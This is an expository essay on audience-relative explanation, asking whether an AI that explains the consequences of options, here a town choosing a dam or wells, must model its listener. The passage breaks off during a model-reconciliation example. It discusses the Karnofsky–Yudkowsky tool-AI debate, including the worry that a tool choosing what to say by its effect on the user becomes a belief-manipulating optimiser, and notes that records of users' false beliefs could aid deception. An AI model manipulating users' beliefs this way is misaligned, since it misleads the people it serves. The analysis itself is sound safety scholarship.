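# Audience-relative explanation and whether an AI must model its listener to explain consequences

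## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Audience-relative explanation is the idea that how good an explanation is depends partly on what the person receiving it already knows and wants to find out. Philosophers call theories built on this idea pragmatic theories of explanation. Many researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people, hold a similar view. The idea matters for any AI system that explains the consequences of several options and leaves the choice to a person. If the idea is right, such a system may need some model of the listener's understanding before it can explain anything well. People who have thought about such systems disagree about whether they need this model and how detailed it would have to be.

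### A dam or wells

Suppose a town needs more water, and a planning system compares raising the dam upstream with drilling a field of wells in the valley. The system must explain the consequences of each option to a hydrologist, a town council member who will vote on the matter, and a farmer who irrigates from the river. It predicts that the higher dam would cost more than the wells, flood some pasture and hold back part of the spring flow. The wells would flood nothing, but groundwater feeds the river in the dry months, so pumping would lower the water table until, after some years, the river ran a tenth lower in August.

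The farmer wrongly believes that wells cannot affect the river. He thinks the underground water that a well draws is unconnected to the water in the river.

The hydrologist would want to see how far and how fast the water table drops, what the system assumed about the gravel under the valley, and how large the errors might be. The council member would want to know the costs, the dates and who loses. Explaining the consequences to the farmer is harder. If the system tells him only that wells are cheaper and flood no land, which is true, he may well favour the option that harms him. Adding that the river will run a tenth lower in August helps, but he may think the figure is a mistake or blame drought, because it doesn't fit his understanding of the ground. He also needs to be told what the hydrologist already knows, that groundwater keeps the river running in summer.

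This doesn't yet show that the system has to know what the farmer believes. Its designers could have it include the link between groundwater and rivers in every report about wells, and the farmer would get what he needs from a system that has no information about him in particular. It is hard to say how many other cases this approach could handle.

### The report step

The question came up in 2012, in a dispute about how to build very powerful AI safely. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine, which he called tool AI. A tool AI works out options and reports on them but does not carry them out. His model was Google Maps, which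 scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, displays the best one in a form the user can easily follow, and leaves the user free to change the settings or ignore the advice.

A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. It must then "Summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", which includes describing the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that score well. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the tool's summary to be deceptive, because neither step is an instruction to maximise anything, so the tool has no goal that deception would serve.

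Karnofsky posted the essay on 11 May 2012, but the design is a year older. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is the record of a phone call and a long run of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In an email of 18 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote the design out as a few lines of pseudo-code, which come to this:

```
for each action a:
    outcome = predict(a, data)
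    score   = U(outcome)
report(the action with the highest score)
```

Here U measures how good an outcome is, and the program builds it from what the user has asked for. The report breaks the chosen action into its parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn named the prediction function and did not comment on the report.

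In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) pointed out that a superintelligent planner's best plan will look more like a list of instructions to run this algorithm, fund that laboratory and write to a certain politician than like "cure all diseases". The people judging the plan will have only a summary to go on, so the machine needs criteria for making summaries that are accurate enough, uncluttered and not designed to seduce the reader. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". He also saw that people can't choose these criteria by the tool method itself, comparing several candidate summaries and picking the best, because they don't know what is being summarised. Practice on toy problems and spot-checks would help a little.

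Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied to Karnofsky in the same year. His complaint was that "describe the consequences to the user" sounds harmless only because it is English. Stated as something a machine could carry out, he argued, it becomes an instruction to model both the user and the world, to predict how closely the user's picture of the world will match the world itself, and to select among possible explanations on that basis. Laid out like Karnofsky's program, it looks like this:

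```
for each explanation e:
    beliefs = predict(what the user believes after hearing e)
    score   = match(beliefs, world)
say(the explanation with the highest score)
```

Karnofsky's tool searches for a best action and then simply displays the result. In Yudkowsky's version, the display step is also a search for a best action, in which the tool chooses what to say by its effect on the user's state of mind. If Yudkowsky is right, the tool has a quantity to maximise after all, and that quantity is a measure of the user's state of mind.

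Yudkowsky had good reason to say that something has to select what an explanation includes. A chess computer's full answer to why it recommends a pawn move would be a search tree of billions of move sequences, and nobody would learn anything from it. But he did not show that the selection has to rely on predictions about the user. Karnofsky answered that programmers have long built interfaces to programs whose raw calculations no one could read, and that the route map is one of them. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anybody could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for working that out. Neither of them produced evidence. The route map does show that a fixed display can work without predicting what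 a user will come to believe, but only for a narrow task, where nearly everyone wants the same few facts and hardly anyone has a false theory of roads like the farmer's false theory of rivers.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky made a concession that others took up years later. He wrote that it was not unthinkable that someone could develop a superhuman planner that does not modify itself and whose thoughts people could read, either directly or in translation, without the system having any algorithm that reasons about what people understand. He added that this would, at the least, be hard. He ruled it out for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible way of representing the world. AIXI's plans are only signals to its outputs, so they contain nothing to translate.

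The concession covers two different kinds of machine. In the first, people can read the planner's thoughts directly, so no translator is needed, but someone has to make the planner think in terms that people share. In the second, a translator must turn an alien plan into sentences about rivers and August without predicting whether people will understand them. Most of the disagreement about listener models concerns the translator.

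After the arrival of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, one critic quoted the remark as a poor guide to what had happened. The critic argued that everyone was now building systems that don't modify themselves and that can explain the consequences of their plans. A defender of the older view replied that such explanations were not impressive in the way that mattered and would not carry over to stronger planners. Someone else contrasted a robot that describes where it will put a red block with a machine that has to explain the costs and benefits of a tax policy, where much of the thinking might not fit into sentences. But the critic still found one part of the remark quite plausible, that it is hard to use language without reasoning internally about what people will understand. This report is concerned with that part, which fluent explanations alone can't settle. A program trained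 on an enormous amount of human writing has learned from people who were fitting their words to readers, and it may have picked up that habit too.

### Listeners, listener models and theory of mind

The listener is the person who receives an explanation, whom much of the research literature calls the "explainee". A listener model is any information inside a system about what its listener knows, believes or wants that affects what the system says. This definition is deliberately broad, and Karnofsky's tool already meets it. The tool's function U comes from what the user asked for, so it holds information about what the user wants, and it determines which action the tool reports. It is therefore more useful to ask what kind of listener model an explaining system has than whether it has one. The table orders the kinds by how much information they hold about the particular person.

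| Level | What the system holds about its listener | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | It prints the planner's raw numbers for whoever happens to read them |
| 1 | A generic listener, built in by designers or learned from text | Every report on wells mentions that groundwater feeds rivers |
| 2 | A category, such as novice or expert | The hydrologist gets the expert version, the other two the plain one |
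| 3 | A record of what this person has asked and been told | The farmer has asked about cost and has seen the August figure |
| 4 | This person's beliefs, false ones included | The farmer thinks that wells cannot affect the river |
| 5 | Nested beliefs, meaning beliefs about beliefs | The farmer thinks that the system knows nothing about his stretch of river |

Level 0 is rarer than it looks. Whoever chose the units and column headings presumably had a reader in mind, so the design already includes a little of level 1.

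Between levels 2 and 3, the system moves from modelling kinds of people to modelling one person. Tallinn drew a similar distinction in his discussion with Karnofsky when he suggested that the imagined tool could predict human behaviour only statistically, never for an individual. Karnofsky didn't fully agree that this would make the tool narrow. He thought it might be impossible for any intelligence to predict a given person very precisely, much as people cannot predict a given insect. They were discussing what people do, not what they understand, but such a limit would also affect the lower rows of the table.

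The gap between levels 3 and 4 is easy to underestimate. At level 3, the system can record that it showed the farmer the August figure, and so avoid repeating it, but it cannot record that he read the figure and didn't believe it. To do that, it must represent what he believes about the world separately from its own predictions.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others, including beliefs that one takes to be false. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes it more loosely as the ability to attribute mental states to others, so a system that merely records what the council member wants might qualify. The stricter definition, which includes false beliefs, provides a better test because when a listener is right about everything that matters, a system can infer their beliefs from its own picture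 of the world, without a separate picture of theirs. That shortcut fails with the farmer, so theory of mind in the strict sense begins at level 4.

Psychologists disagree about how people understand other minds. Cuzzolin describes one account in which a person holds something like a theory of other minds, and another in which a person simulates others by reasoning as if in their position. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should start from simulation. A system that used simulation to explain wells to the farmer would go wrong unless it also replaced its own belief about groundwater with his false one, because it would otherwise imagine a farmer who knows what it knows.

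Cuzzolin cites an argument that machine theory of mind requires at least second-order models, which belong at level 5, and that one-way models, such as a person's mental picture of an AI, are not enough. This argument concerns mutual understanding between people and machines in general, and explaining two water schemes may require less. But if the farmer distrusts the August figure because he thinks the system has no information about his stretch of river, addressing that suspicion would help him more than giving him more detail about aquifers.

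### The argument

With these terms in place, the case that an explaining system must model its listener runs as follows.

1. A good explanation depends on what the listener knows and wants.
2. A system can reliably fit its explanations to what the listener knows and wants only if it represents these things.
3. To represent them is to model the listener's understanding.

Therefore a reliable explainer of consequences must model its listener.

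The conclusion follows from the three premises if their words keep the same meaning throughout, but several of the words can change meaning. Which facts to tell the farmer and how to connect them may depend on him, but Premise 1 doesn't mean that the facts themselves do. Pumping lowers the river in August whatever he thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether the listener affects what counts as an explanation or only what counts as a helpful one.

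The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and especially on what "reliably" means there. A system that tells everybody about groundwater will serve most farmers, because most of those who are missing a link are missing the same one. It is reliable across the population, even though it will fail the occasional farmer whose mistake is unusual. The listener may also adapt the explanation to their own needs. A Google Maps user who dislikes a route can change the settings and look again, and the program needs no information about why.

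Premise 3 shifts from "knows and wants" to "understanding", but a system could store the fact that the council member cares about cost without representing what she understands about aquifers. Karnofsky's U similarly records wants but not beliefs.

How strong the conclusion is depends on the level at which one reads it. If a generic listener is enough, it means little more than that somebody should write reports with readers in mind, and even Karnofsky's tool meets that requirement. At level 4, it means that no machine can dependably explain consequences to people without theory of mind, which is a strong claim and much closer to what Yudkowsky had in view. Even this is weaker than his restatement, because a system may represent the farmer's mistake and use it only to decide whether to include a paragraph on groundwater, without searching through everything it might say for whatever would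 move the farmer's beliefs furthest. The difference matters for safety because a record of someone's false beliefs would also help in misleading them, and some designers would keep such records away from the planner altogether.

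## Three ways an explanation can depend on its audience

According to Premise 1, a good explanation depends on what the listener knows and wants. It can depend on the question they ask, on what they already know, and on what they plan to do with the answer. A system would have to learn about each in a different way.

Suppose the council member asks why wells would lower the river in August. If she means August rather than April, the answer is that groundwater feeds the river in the dry months. If she means wells rather than the dam, the answer is that wells take groundwater while the dam holds back spring flow. The right answer depends on which comparison she has in mind, even though her words and the facts about the valley are the same in both cases.

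Background knowledge matters even when two people ask the same question. The hydrologist can work out the fall in the river from a figure for the fall in the water table, but the farmer can't because he doesn't believe the two are connected.

People who ask the same question and know the same things can still have different purposes. If the farmer took a course in hydrology, he and the hydrologist might both ask why the river would fall by a tenth. The hydrologist wants to check the prediction, so she needs the assumptions about the gravel. The farmer wants to keep irrigating, so he would rather hear how much less the river would fall if the town pumped less in summer.

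Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, argues that other pragmatic philosophers miss the distinction between a listener's knowledge and her purpose. Their theories account for what she knows and which further facts she suspects are relevant, but not why she suspects those facts. Faye answers that relevance depends partly on her background knowledge and partly on what she wants to know.

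### Why-questions

One of the most influential pragmatic theories comes from Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. Three things determine which question someone is asking, and he writes the question as a triple:

```
Q = (Pk, X, R)

Pk   the topic: the fact to be explained
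X    the contrast class: the topic together with its alternatives
R    the relevance relation: what sort of thing counts as a reason
```

His example is a warped conductor in a power station. Someone who asks why it is warped may be asking why this conductor is warped rather than that one, or why it is warped rather than still straight. People may also want different kinds of reason. One person may want the events that led to the warping, such as a human error or moisture in a switch. Another, who already knows those events, may want the standing conditions that allowed them to warp the metal, such as a magnetic field. A third may suppose, perhaps mistakenly, that the warp has a function and want to know what it is.

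A direct answer has the form "Pk, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic Pk is true, the other members of the contrast class X are false, A is true, and A bears the relation R to Pk and X. On van Fraassen's view, the word "because" adds only the last claim. In his example, the milkman's clatter wakes him at seven and someone asks why he got up. He cites the milkman if he thinks they want the events leading up to it, but if he thinks they want a motive, he says that he had no reason, really, and got up from force of habit.

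People in a conversation also accept a body of theory and information, which van Fraassen calls K. A why-question arises only if K implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and doesn't rule out every relevant answer. Asking why Peter rather than Paul has a disease makes no sense if both have it. People also use K to judge answers in three ways.

The simplest is to ask how probable K makes A. If K implies that A is false, the answer is out.

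Van Fraassen next considers how far the answer, A, favours the topic over its alternatives. He uses only part of the background knowledge, K, because the whole of K includes the topic and so makes it certain whatever the answer is. He admits that neither he nor anyone else can say much about how to select that part. An answer can favour a topic while making it less probable. In his example, the topic and nine alternatives each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 but lowers the alternatives' probabilities to almost zero, leaving the topic far more probable than any of them.

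The last test compares A with other possible answers, one of which may make A irrelevant. At one university, each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women had a lower admission rate overall because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. If we know only the overall rates, Janet's sex seems to explain why she was turned down. Once we know that she applied to the history department, her sex has no further bearing on our estimate of her chances, so the department is the better answer. Van Fraassen had less confidence in these tests than in his account of questions, and he offered no formula for combining them.

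He says that K depends on who the questioner and audience are, which is how background knowledge enters the theory. This is a problem in the town's case, because the theory gives each conversation a single K, and the farmer and the planning system don't share one. If K is the system's beliefs, "because groundwater feeds the river in summer" is an excellent answer to why wells would lower the river. The same answer fails the first test if K is the farmer's beliefs, and the question doesn't even arise, since the farmer denies that wells would lower the river.

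Such a mismatch can do harm. Van Fraassen calls an answer relatively complete if it settles the question once we add what the questioner presupposes. If you ask a woman whether she wore the black hat or the white one yesterday, "not the white one" is enough, provided you are right to assume she wore one of them. He extends the definition to answers that are complete relative to any given theory. Suppose the farmer asks whether wells would harm his farm, assuming they could do so only by flooding it. "They flood nothing" is true and, relative to his theory, complete, but he would falsely conclude from it that wells would not harm his farm.

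If explanations depended only on the question, premise 1 would cause no such difficulty, because the listener supplies the question and the system only has to interpret it. Interpreting it isn't always easy. Faye credits Bengt Hansson with observing that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" means something different depending on which word the speaker stresses, and people seldom mark stress when they type. But the system can ask which contrast someone has in mind when the question leaves it unclear.

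A question can also reveal a false belief. If the farmer asks why wells would not affect the river, the system can tell from its own knowledge of the valley that his question presupposes something false. It can then deny the presupposition, which van Fraassen calls a correction, without a separate record of the farmer's beliefs. But if he asks only about cost, his question contains no sign of the mistake.

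### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen introduces his theory with a ghost story. The narrator is having tea on a terrace with an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower moves towards them. He asks, mostly in annoyance, why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier takes the question seriously and answers that he had the tower built in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor of his greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The tower's height determines the length of its shadow, he explains, because the sun keeps to its course and light travels in straight lines.

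That night a housemaid tells the guest a different story. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he was madly in love with. It had to be that high because he had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love.

The story concerns a well-known problem for the idea that explaining a fact means deducing it from laws and other facts. Given the position of the sun, we can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the tower, or the height from the length, but normally only the first calculation seems to explain anything. Van Fraassen suggests that the difference comes from what people want to know. In the Chevalier's version the height explains the shadow, while in the housemaid's version the shadow explains the height.

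According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the obvious reply, made by Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon among others, is that the shadow doesn't cause the tower's height in either version. In the housemaid's version, the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of that length causes the height. We could also say that she gives the tower's function rather than its cause. Either way, the direction of causation is the same whoever is asking. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several accounts of that direction that don't mention anyone's interests, and van Fraassen's story doesn't refute them.

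This objection seems right. Engineers might choose the dam's height so that the reservoir holds enough water for a dry year, and the height then determines how much pasture floods. Someone who asks why the pasture floods should hear about the height, and someone who asks why the dam is so high should hear about dry years. The story does show that a person's question determines which of two true accounts they should get. This conclusion is weaker than the one van Fraassen wanted, but it is enough for a system that has to choose what to say.

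### Limits on relevance

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made a more general objection in 1987, that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Suppose someone asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than another day that year, and the relation they have in mind is astral influence. Then a true description of the positions of the stars and planets is relevant by definition, and astrological theory may well connect it with his death. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that on van Fraassen's theory almost anything can explain almost anything. He could add limits, but they argued that he would then have to admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which his wider philosophy of science denies.

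Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that van Fraassen had already set limits on relevance, a point they take from Alan Richardson. Accepted science first determines which factors are relevant, and the questioner's interests then select among those. As van Fraassen writes, "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Astrology is not accepted science, so the right response is to reject the Kennedy question without scoring an astrologer's answer.

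Lloyd and Anderson also limit when a listener's opinions entitle them to reject a question. In one of their examples, Jane explains a person's lung cancer by citing two packs of cigarettes a day for twenty years. Dick is certain that smoking is irrelevant. If his only ground is a tarot reader's word, he has no right to reject the question. To reject it, he would need a scientific theory that he was justified in holding.

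The reply works, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drawback. A scientific explanation becomes any explanation that uses current science and a relevance relation that scientists currently accept. Scientists sometimes argue about whether a model explains anything, even when its truth is not at issue, and this definition doesn't help them settle the argument. The best defence of van Fraassen is that no other theory does better.

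The two steps are useful in themselves for premise 1. A system that followed them would never blame the phases of the moon for a low river, even if the farmer would readily accept that explanation. The candidate facts come from hydrology, and the farmer affects only which of them the system chooses. Knowing about him could help it choose well, and mistakes about him could make it choose badly, but it would have no reason to tell him anything false.

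### Explaining as an act

In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Peter Achinstein (1985) remarks that critics and defenders of the standard theories may not mean the same thing by "pragmatic". His own theory starts with the explainer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he treats explaining as an illocutionary act, something we do in speaking, like promising or warning. The explainer must intend to make the answer to some question understandable. An explanation is then a pair consisting of a proposition and a type of act. Newton's explanation of the tides pairs the proposition that the moon's gravity causes them with the act of explaining why they occur.

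This lets Achinstein separate correct explanations from good ones. An explanation is correct if its proposition is true, but it may still be bad if it doesn't suit its audience's abilities and interests. If the system told the farmer that pumping would reduce the hydraulic head in an unconfined aquifer, the explanation would be correct but useless to him. An explanation is good if it follows suitable instructions, such as to give a cause or to describe the smallest parts involved. Achinstein thinks no single set of instructions suits every audience, even within science. He conjectures that someone will be able to find a counterexample to any objective and universal criteria a philosopher proposes.

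Achinstein's main example is Ernest Rutherford's 1911 explanation of how atoms scatter alpha particles. Rutherford supposed that an atom's positive charge sits in a very small nucleus, and from this he derived a formula for the amount of scattering at each angle. Achinstein argues that the formula alone could satisfy the usual philosophical criteria for an explanation and still be worse than Rutherford's account, because physicists at the time wanted an explanation at the subatomic level.

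But the nucleus may be relevant to scattering because of facts about atoms rather than the physicists' interests. The encyclopedia entry compares this possibility with John Norton's view that particular facts about the world, rather than a universal logic, determine which inductive inferences are reliable. An explanation would then still depend on its context, but that context would be the subject matter rather than the audience. In the valley, too, the reason to mention groundwater might be how this river works, and the system could then learn to mention it from hydrology alone.

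On a strict reading of Achinstein, a machine without intentions doesn't explain anything, so Karnofsky's tool would only print propositions that a person could use to explain. That settles whether an explaining system must have the listener in mind, but only by definition. The town needs true statements that suit their readers, and a printed report can contain those whether or not the machine that produced it had intentions.

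Faye goes further than Achinstein, who distinguishes correct explanations from good ones, and makes communication part of what an explanation is. He treats an explanation as a deliberate answer to a definite question, and the answer has to be informative relative to what both parties know. He also argues that purposes matter inside physics. When an atom emits and reabsorbs radiation, its spectral lines broaden, and physicists have six ways of treating the broadening, using three different equations. None has priority, and physicists choose the one that suits their problem. But Faye grants that the causal explanation is the same throughout, which weakens the example. The purpose changes the mathematics, and someone who thinks that explaining an event means giving its causes can agree with that.

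How much purposes differ between people matters a good deal for premise 1. "Pragmatic" can mean useful for goals that nearly everybody shares, such as predicting and controlling things, or it can mean dependent on the psychology of particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two senses and argues that nobody can tell from an armchair how widely people differ in what they find explanatory. It cites some evidence of common patterns. Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that cite relationships which continue to hold when circumstances change. Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng found that, when an effect has a single candidate cause, people prefer to describe the cause at the level that maximises this difference:

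```
Pr(effect, given the cause) - Pr(effect, given no cause)
```

Designers could build such preferences into a generic listener, which might work well for some purposes. But it wouldn't reveal that the farmer has never connected wells with rivers, because people who like the same kinds of explanations can still have very different gaps in their knowledge.

### The objectivist view

Philosophers who think explanation is objective accept most of what the pragmatists say about listeners. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, Carl Hempel agrees that explaining something to a person means making it intelligible to them, and that what explains a fact to one person may not explain it to another. He points out that the same is true of proofs. For example, an argument that satisfies a beginner in geometry may not count as a proof to a mathematician,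 whose own proof may mean nothing to the beginner. But mathematicians also have a concept of proof that doesn't refer to anyone, and Hempel wanted a similar concept of explanation. He proposed that to explain an event scientifically is to show how it follows from general laws and particular facts, either with certainty or, if the laws are statistical, with high probability.

He illustrates the gap between the two concepts with a newspaper story about a man who was puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood under the thermostat, so it warmed the thermostat and the heating went off. Telling the man where the set was was enough to satisfy him, whether or not he knew how thermostats work. But the set's position explains the cold only because certain laws connect the two, even if he never thinks of them.

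Hempel also accepts that explanations depend on the question. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 has infinitely many aspects, down to the temperature at each point in the lava, so nobody can explain the whole of it. We can explain only particular facts about it, such as that it lasted a certain number of hours, and which ones we try to explain depends on the context of the inquiry. An objectivist can therefore accept van Fraassen's contrast classes as a more exact way to say which fact needs explaining. But once that fact is specified, objectivists deny that anyone's interests affect what explains it.

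Peter Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) gives the most useful version of this view here. It describes an ideal explanatory text for each event. This text contains the event's whole causal history, including every mechanism, derives every law involved from deeper theory, and gives the probabilities where chance plays a part. The text might be infinitely long, and no one will ever write one out. Scientists want to be able to produce any part of it on demand.

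A statement is explanatory to the degree that it reduces our uncertainty about what is in the ideal explanatory text. Railton puts his examples on a scale. Saying that a muon decayed because it was unstable gives a little information, and saying that a Geiger counter is clicking because there is uranium in a nearby rock gives somewhat more. His account of a weed that survived a dose of herbicide ranks higher. A healthy plant has a 0.9999 chance of living another day, the spray reduced this to 0.05, and the plant lived by chance. Physics and chemistry textbooks come near the top. People often give less information than they could, and Railton's reasons include an audience that knows too much, knows too little, isn't interested or is short of time, but none of these changes what is in the ideal text.

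In a later essay, *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, Railton objects to the one place where Hempel made explanation relative to what people know. Hempel thought that a statistical explanation holds only relative to the current state of knowledge. If new evidence lowered the probability of the event, he had to say that the explanation was no longer available but had been correct before. Railton finds this odd, since the new evidence surely shows that the explanation was never quite right. Likewise, if hydrologists found a layer of clay that cut the river off from the wells, the system's account of August would have been wrong from the start for both the hydrologist and the farmer.

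Some philosophers define explanation without reference to an audience. Salmon held what Lloyd and Anderson call the ontic view, on which the explanation is the state of affairs itself and we need words only to communicate it. On this view, the sinking water table would explain the low river even if nobody mentioned it. Nickel lists Salmon's theory among the causal accounts of explanation, along with one by David Lewis.

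Objectivism's great strength is that it explains how a listener can be satisfied with a wrong explanation. The farmer may be content with drought as the reason the river is low, but if the wells lowered the river, drought doesn't explain it. Objectivism also explains how the system can give three people different reports without contradicting itself, since each report is part of the same text.

Still, premise 1 holds if "good" means good for the person who hears the explanation, because both sides accept the premise in that sense. Objectivists reject the stronger claim that the listener helps determine what explains what, but the argument about AI doesn't need that claim. Lloyd and Anderson reach a similar conclusion about science. People can consult an ideal text only through the theories they currently accept, so they will accept, give and judge the same explanations whether they follow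 van Fraassen or Railton. A designer who sides with Railton therefore still has to choose what to say.

Railton says that we would tailor what we tell to the needs of the context, but his theory includes no account of how. He measures explanatory information in what he calls a standard context, in which the listener understands every concept in the ideal text but doesn't know what the text contains. This listener is itself generic, and unusual in having an expert's vocabulary but no knowledge of the case. A hydrologist newly arrived in the valley comes close. The farmer is very different, since he lacks some of the concepts and has a false belief rather than mere ignorance. Railton also admits that a remark such as "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words" counts as slightly explanatory, although it would help nobody.

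The ideal text for the river's fall in August would cover the gravel, the pumps, the weather and the flow of groundwater. A planner with perfect access to it could determine how much each of these contributes to the fall, but not which of them the farmer has overlooked. That information has to come from the farmer or from the designers' guesses about farmers in general.

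## Explanations defined by what the listener believes

Railton's ideal text is the same for everyone, so a system that worked from it might happen to pick out the facts the farmer needs without any record of his mistake. That would count against premise 2, the claim that a reliable explainer must represent what its listener knows and wants. Some philosophers and computer scientists leave less room for such luck by making the listener's beliefs part of the definition of an explanation. Under their definitions, nobody can tell from facts about the valley alone whether a statement explains anything to the farmer.

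### Removing surprise

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed an account of this kind from 1980 onwards. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe its main idea. A fact needs explaining when it surprises someone, which means that they would have given it a low probability before they learned it. To explain the fact is to supply information that would have made it less surprising in that earlier state of belief:

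```
Pr(fact, given the information) > Pr(fact)

Both probabilities are the listener's own,
from before he or she learned the fact.
```

In an example that Harding and colleagues adapt from Gärdenfors, Alice comes back from a work trip and Bob asks why she is tanned. "I was just in Rome" is a good answer because Bob can work out that the sun shone and Alice spent time outdoors. It may be a poor answer if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew about the trip.

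Suppose the town has drilled its wells and, some years later, the river runs low in August. Beforehand, the farmer and the hydrologist would both have put the chance of that at 0.2. If the system says that the town pumped heavily all summer, her figure might rise to 0.8, but his stays at 0.2 because he thinks pumping has nothing to do with the river. On Gärdenfors's definition, that true sentence is an explanation for her but not for him.

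The definition is too broad, though. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone with the right gaps in their knowledge might find this less surprising after hearing about the pills, even though the pills didn't prevent anything. Gärdenfors later tried to account for causation by checking whether the supposed cause raises the probability of the effect once we remove that cause from the listener's beliefs. Harding and colleagues reply that attempts to reduce causation to probability have fallen out of favour for many reasons.

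This objection does little to weaken premise 2. If an explanation must also cite a real cause, the system needs to know more about the valley, but it still needs to know which causes the farmer would recognise as causes.

### Changing what the listener believes

Gärdenfors's account deals with facts that the listener has already accepted. A system that reports on wells nobody has drilled yet must explain a consequence that the farmer doesn't expect at all. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, give a definition that covers this case:

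```
α explains β to listener i if,
after i revises his or her beliefs to take in α,
    i believes β, and
    i's beliefs are still consistent
```

The word "revises" is important because the farmer would contradict himself if he simply added "wells lower the river" to his beliefs. Revision lets him give up the false belief instead. Shvo and colleagues point out that most logical treatments of explanation only let people add beliefs, so they can't describe a listener who has to change his mind.

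The definition comes from six requirements. An account of explanation must cover several agents at once, of any type, from a person to a neural network. It must allow their beliefs to be false or incomplete. The explainer must be able to reason about what the listener believes and how the listener will revise those beliefs on hearing something new. Finally, the account must allow explanations that mention beliefs. For example, you might explain why you never told a friend where the party was by saying you thought she knew.

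The main example is a wet floor in a shared house. Bob knows about a hole in the roof but slept through the rain in a windowless room. Tom has just come back from a trip, so he noticed the rain but doesn't know about the hole. Mary knows both facts and tells each man the one he is missing, so Bob learns that it rained and Tom learns about the hole.

Shvo and colleagues also describe what happens when Mary is wrong about Bob. If she forgets that he knows about the hole, she tells him about both the rain and the hole, which is more than he needs. If she confuses him with Tom, she tells him only about the hole and he remains puzzled. If she thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she says nothing. The last two mistakes are more serious because Mary credits Bob with knowledge he doesn't have and so leaves him without an explanation.

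The definition supports premise 2 most clearly when the listener's questions don't reveal his mistake, as when the farmer asks only about cost. If the system believes that wells lower the river and that the farmer believes they don't, it can detect the disagreement and raise the subject itself. Shvo and colleagues call this disagreement a discrepancy, and detecting one requires theory of mind in the strict sense.

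One of their theorems shows that if the explainer and the listener have the same beliefs, and would still share them after any series of messages, then whatever explains something to one explains it to the other. In that case, the explainer doesn't need to think about the listener. Shvo and colleagues admit that this is a strong condition. The hydrologist only comes close to meeting it.

There is a larger gap between the definition and premise 2. Shvo and colleagues note that Mary could explain the wet floor to Bob and Tom together by telling them that it rained and that there is a hole in the roof. Her statement would meet the definition even if she had no idea which of them lacked which fact. The listener's beliefs determine whether a statement explains, but it doesn't follow that the speaker has to represent those beliefs to make the statement.

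Another weakness of the definition is that if the farmer trusts the system enough to believe whatever it tells him, "the river will run a tenth lower in August" counts as an explanation of itself. He would know the consequence but understand it no better. Shvo and colleagues favour explanations that the speaker believes, that contain nothing unnecessary and that the listener would find plausible, but a bare assertion to a trusting listener can meet all three criteria.

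### Reconciling two models

Computer scientists who work on planning have turned the idea into a procedure. A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal, usually the best one by some measure. Older planners explained a plan by showing that it was correct in their own model of the problem. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy. It may satisfy an expert who is debugging the planner, but it doesn't help someone who has a different model of the problem. The paper proposes that the planner explain its plan by correcting the listener's model until the plan is the best one in that model too.

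To apply this to the town, let "cost" cover everything that counts against an option, including money, lost pasture and lost river water, measured on one scale. In the system's model, the dam costs 11 and the wells cost 14, so it recommends the dam. The farmer is unaware of three facts. Wells lower the river, which adds 6 to their cost. The dam would force the town to move a road, which adds 1 to its cost. Power for pumping has become more expensive, which adds 0.5 to the cost of the wells. In his model, therefore, the dam costs 10 and the wells cost 7.5.

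The system proceeds in four steps.

1. It finds the best option in its own model, which is the dam.
2. It checks whether the dam is also best in its estimate of the farmer's model. It isn't.
3. It lists the differences between the two models.
4. It searches through sets of corrections, starting with the smallest, and stops when it finds a set that makes the dam best in the farmer's corrected model.

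With three differences there are eight possible sets:

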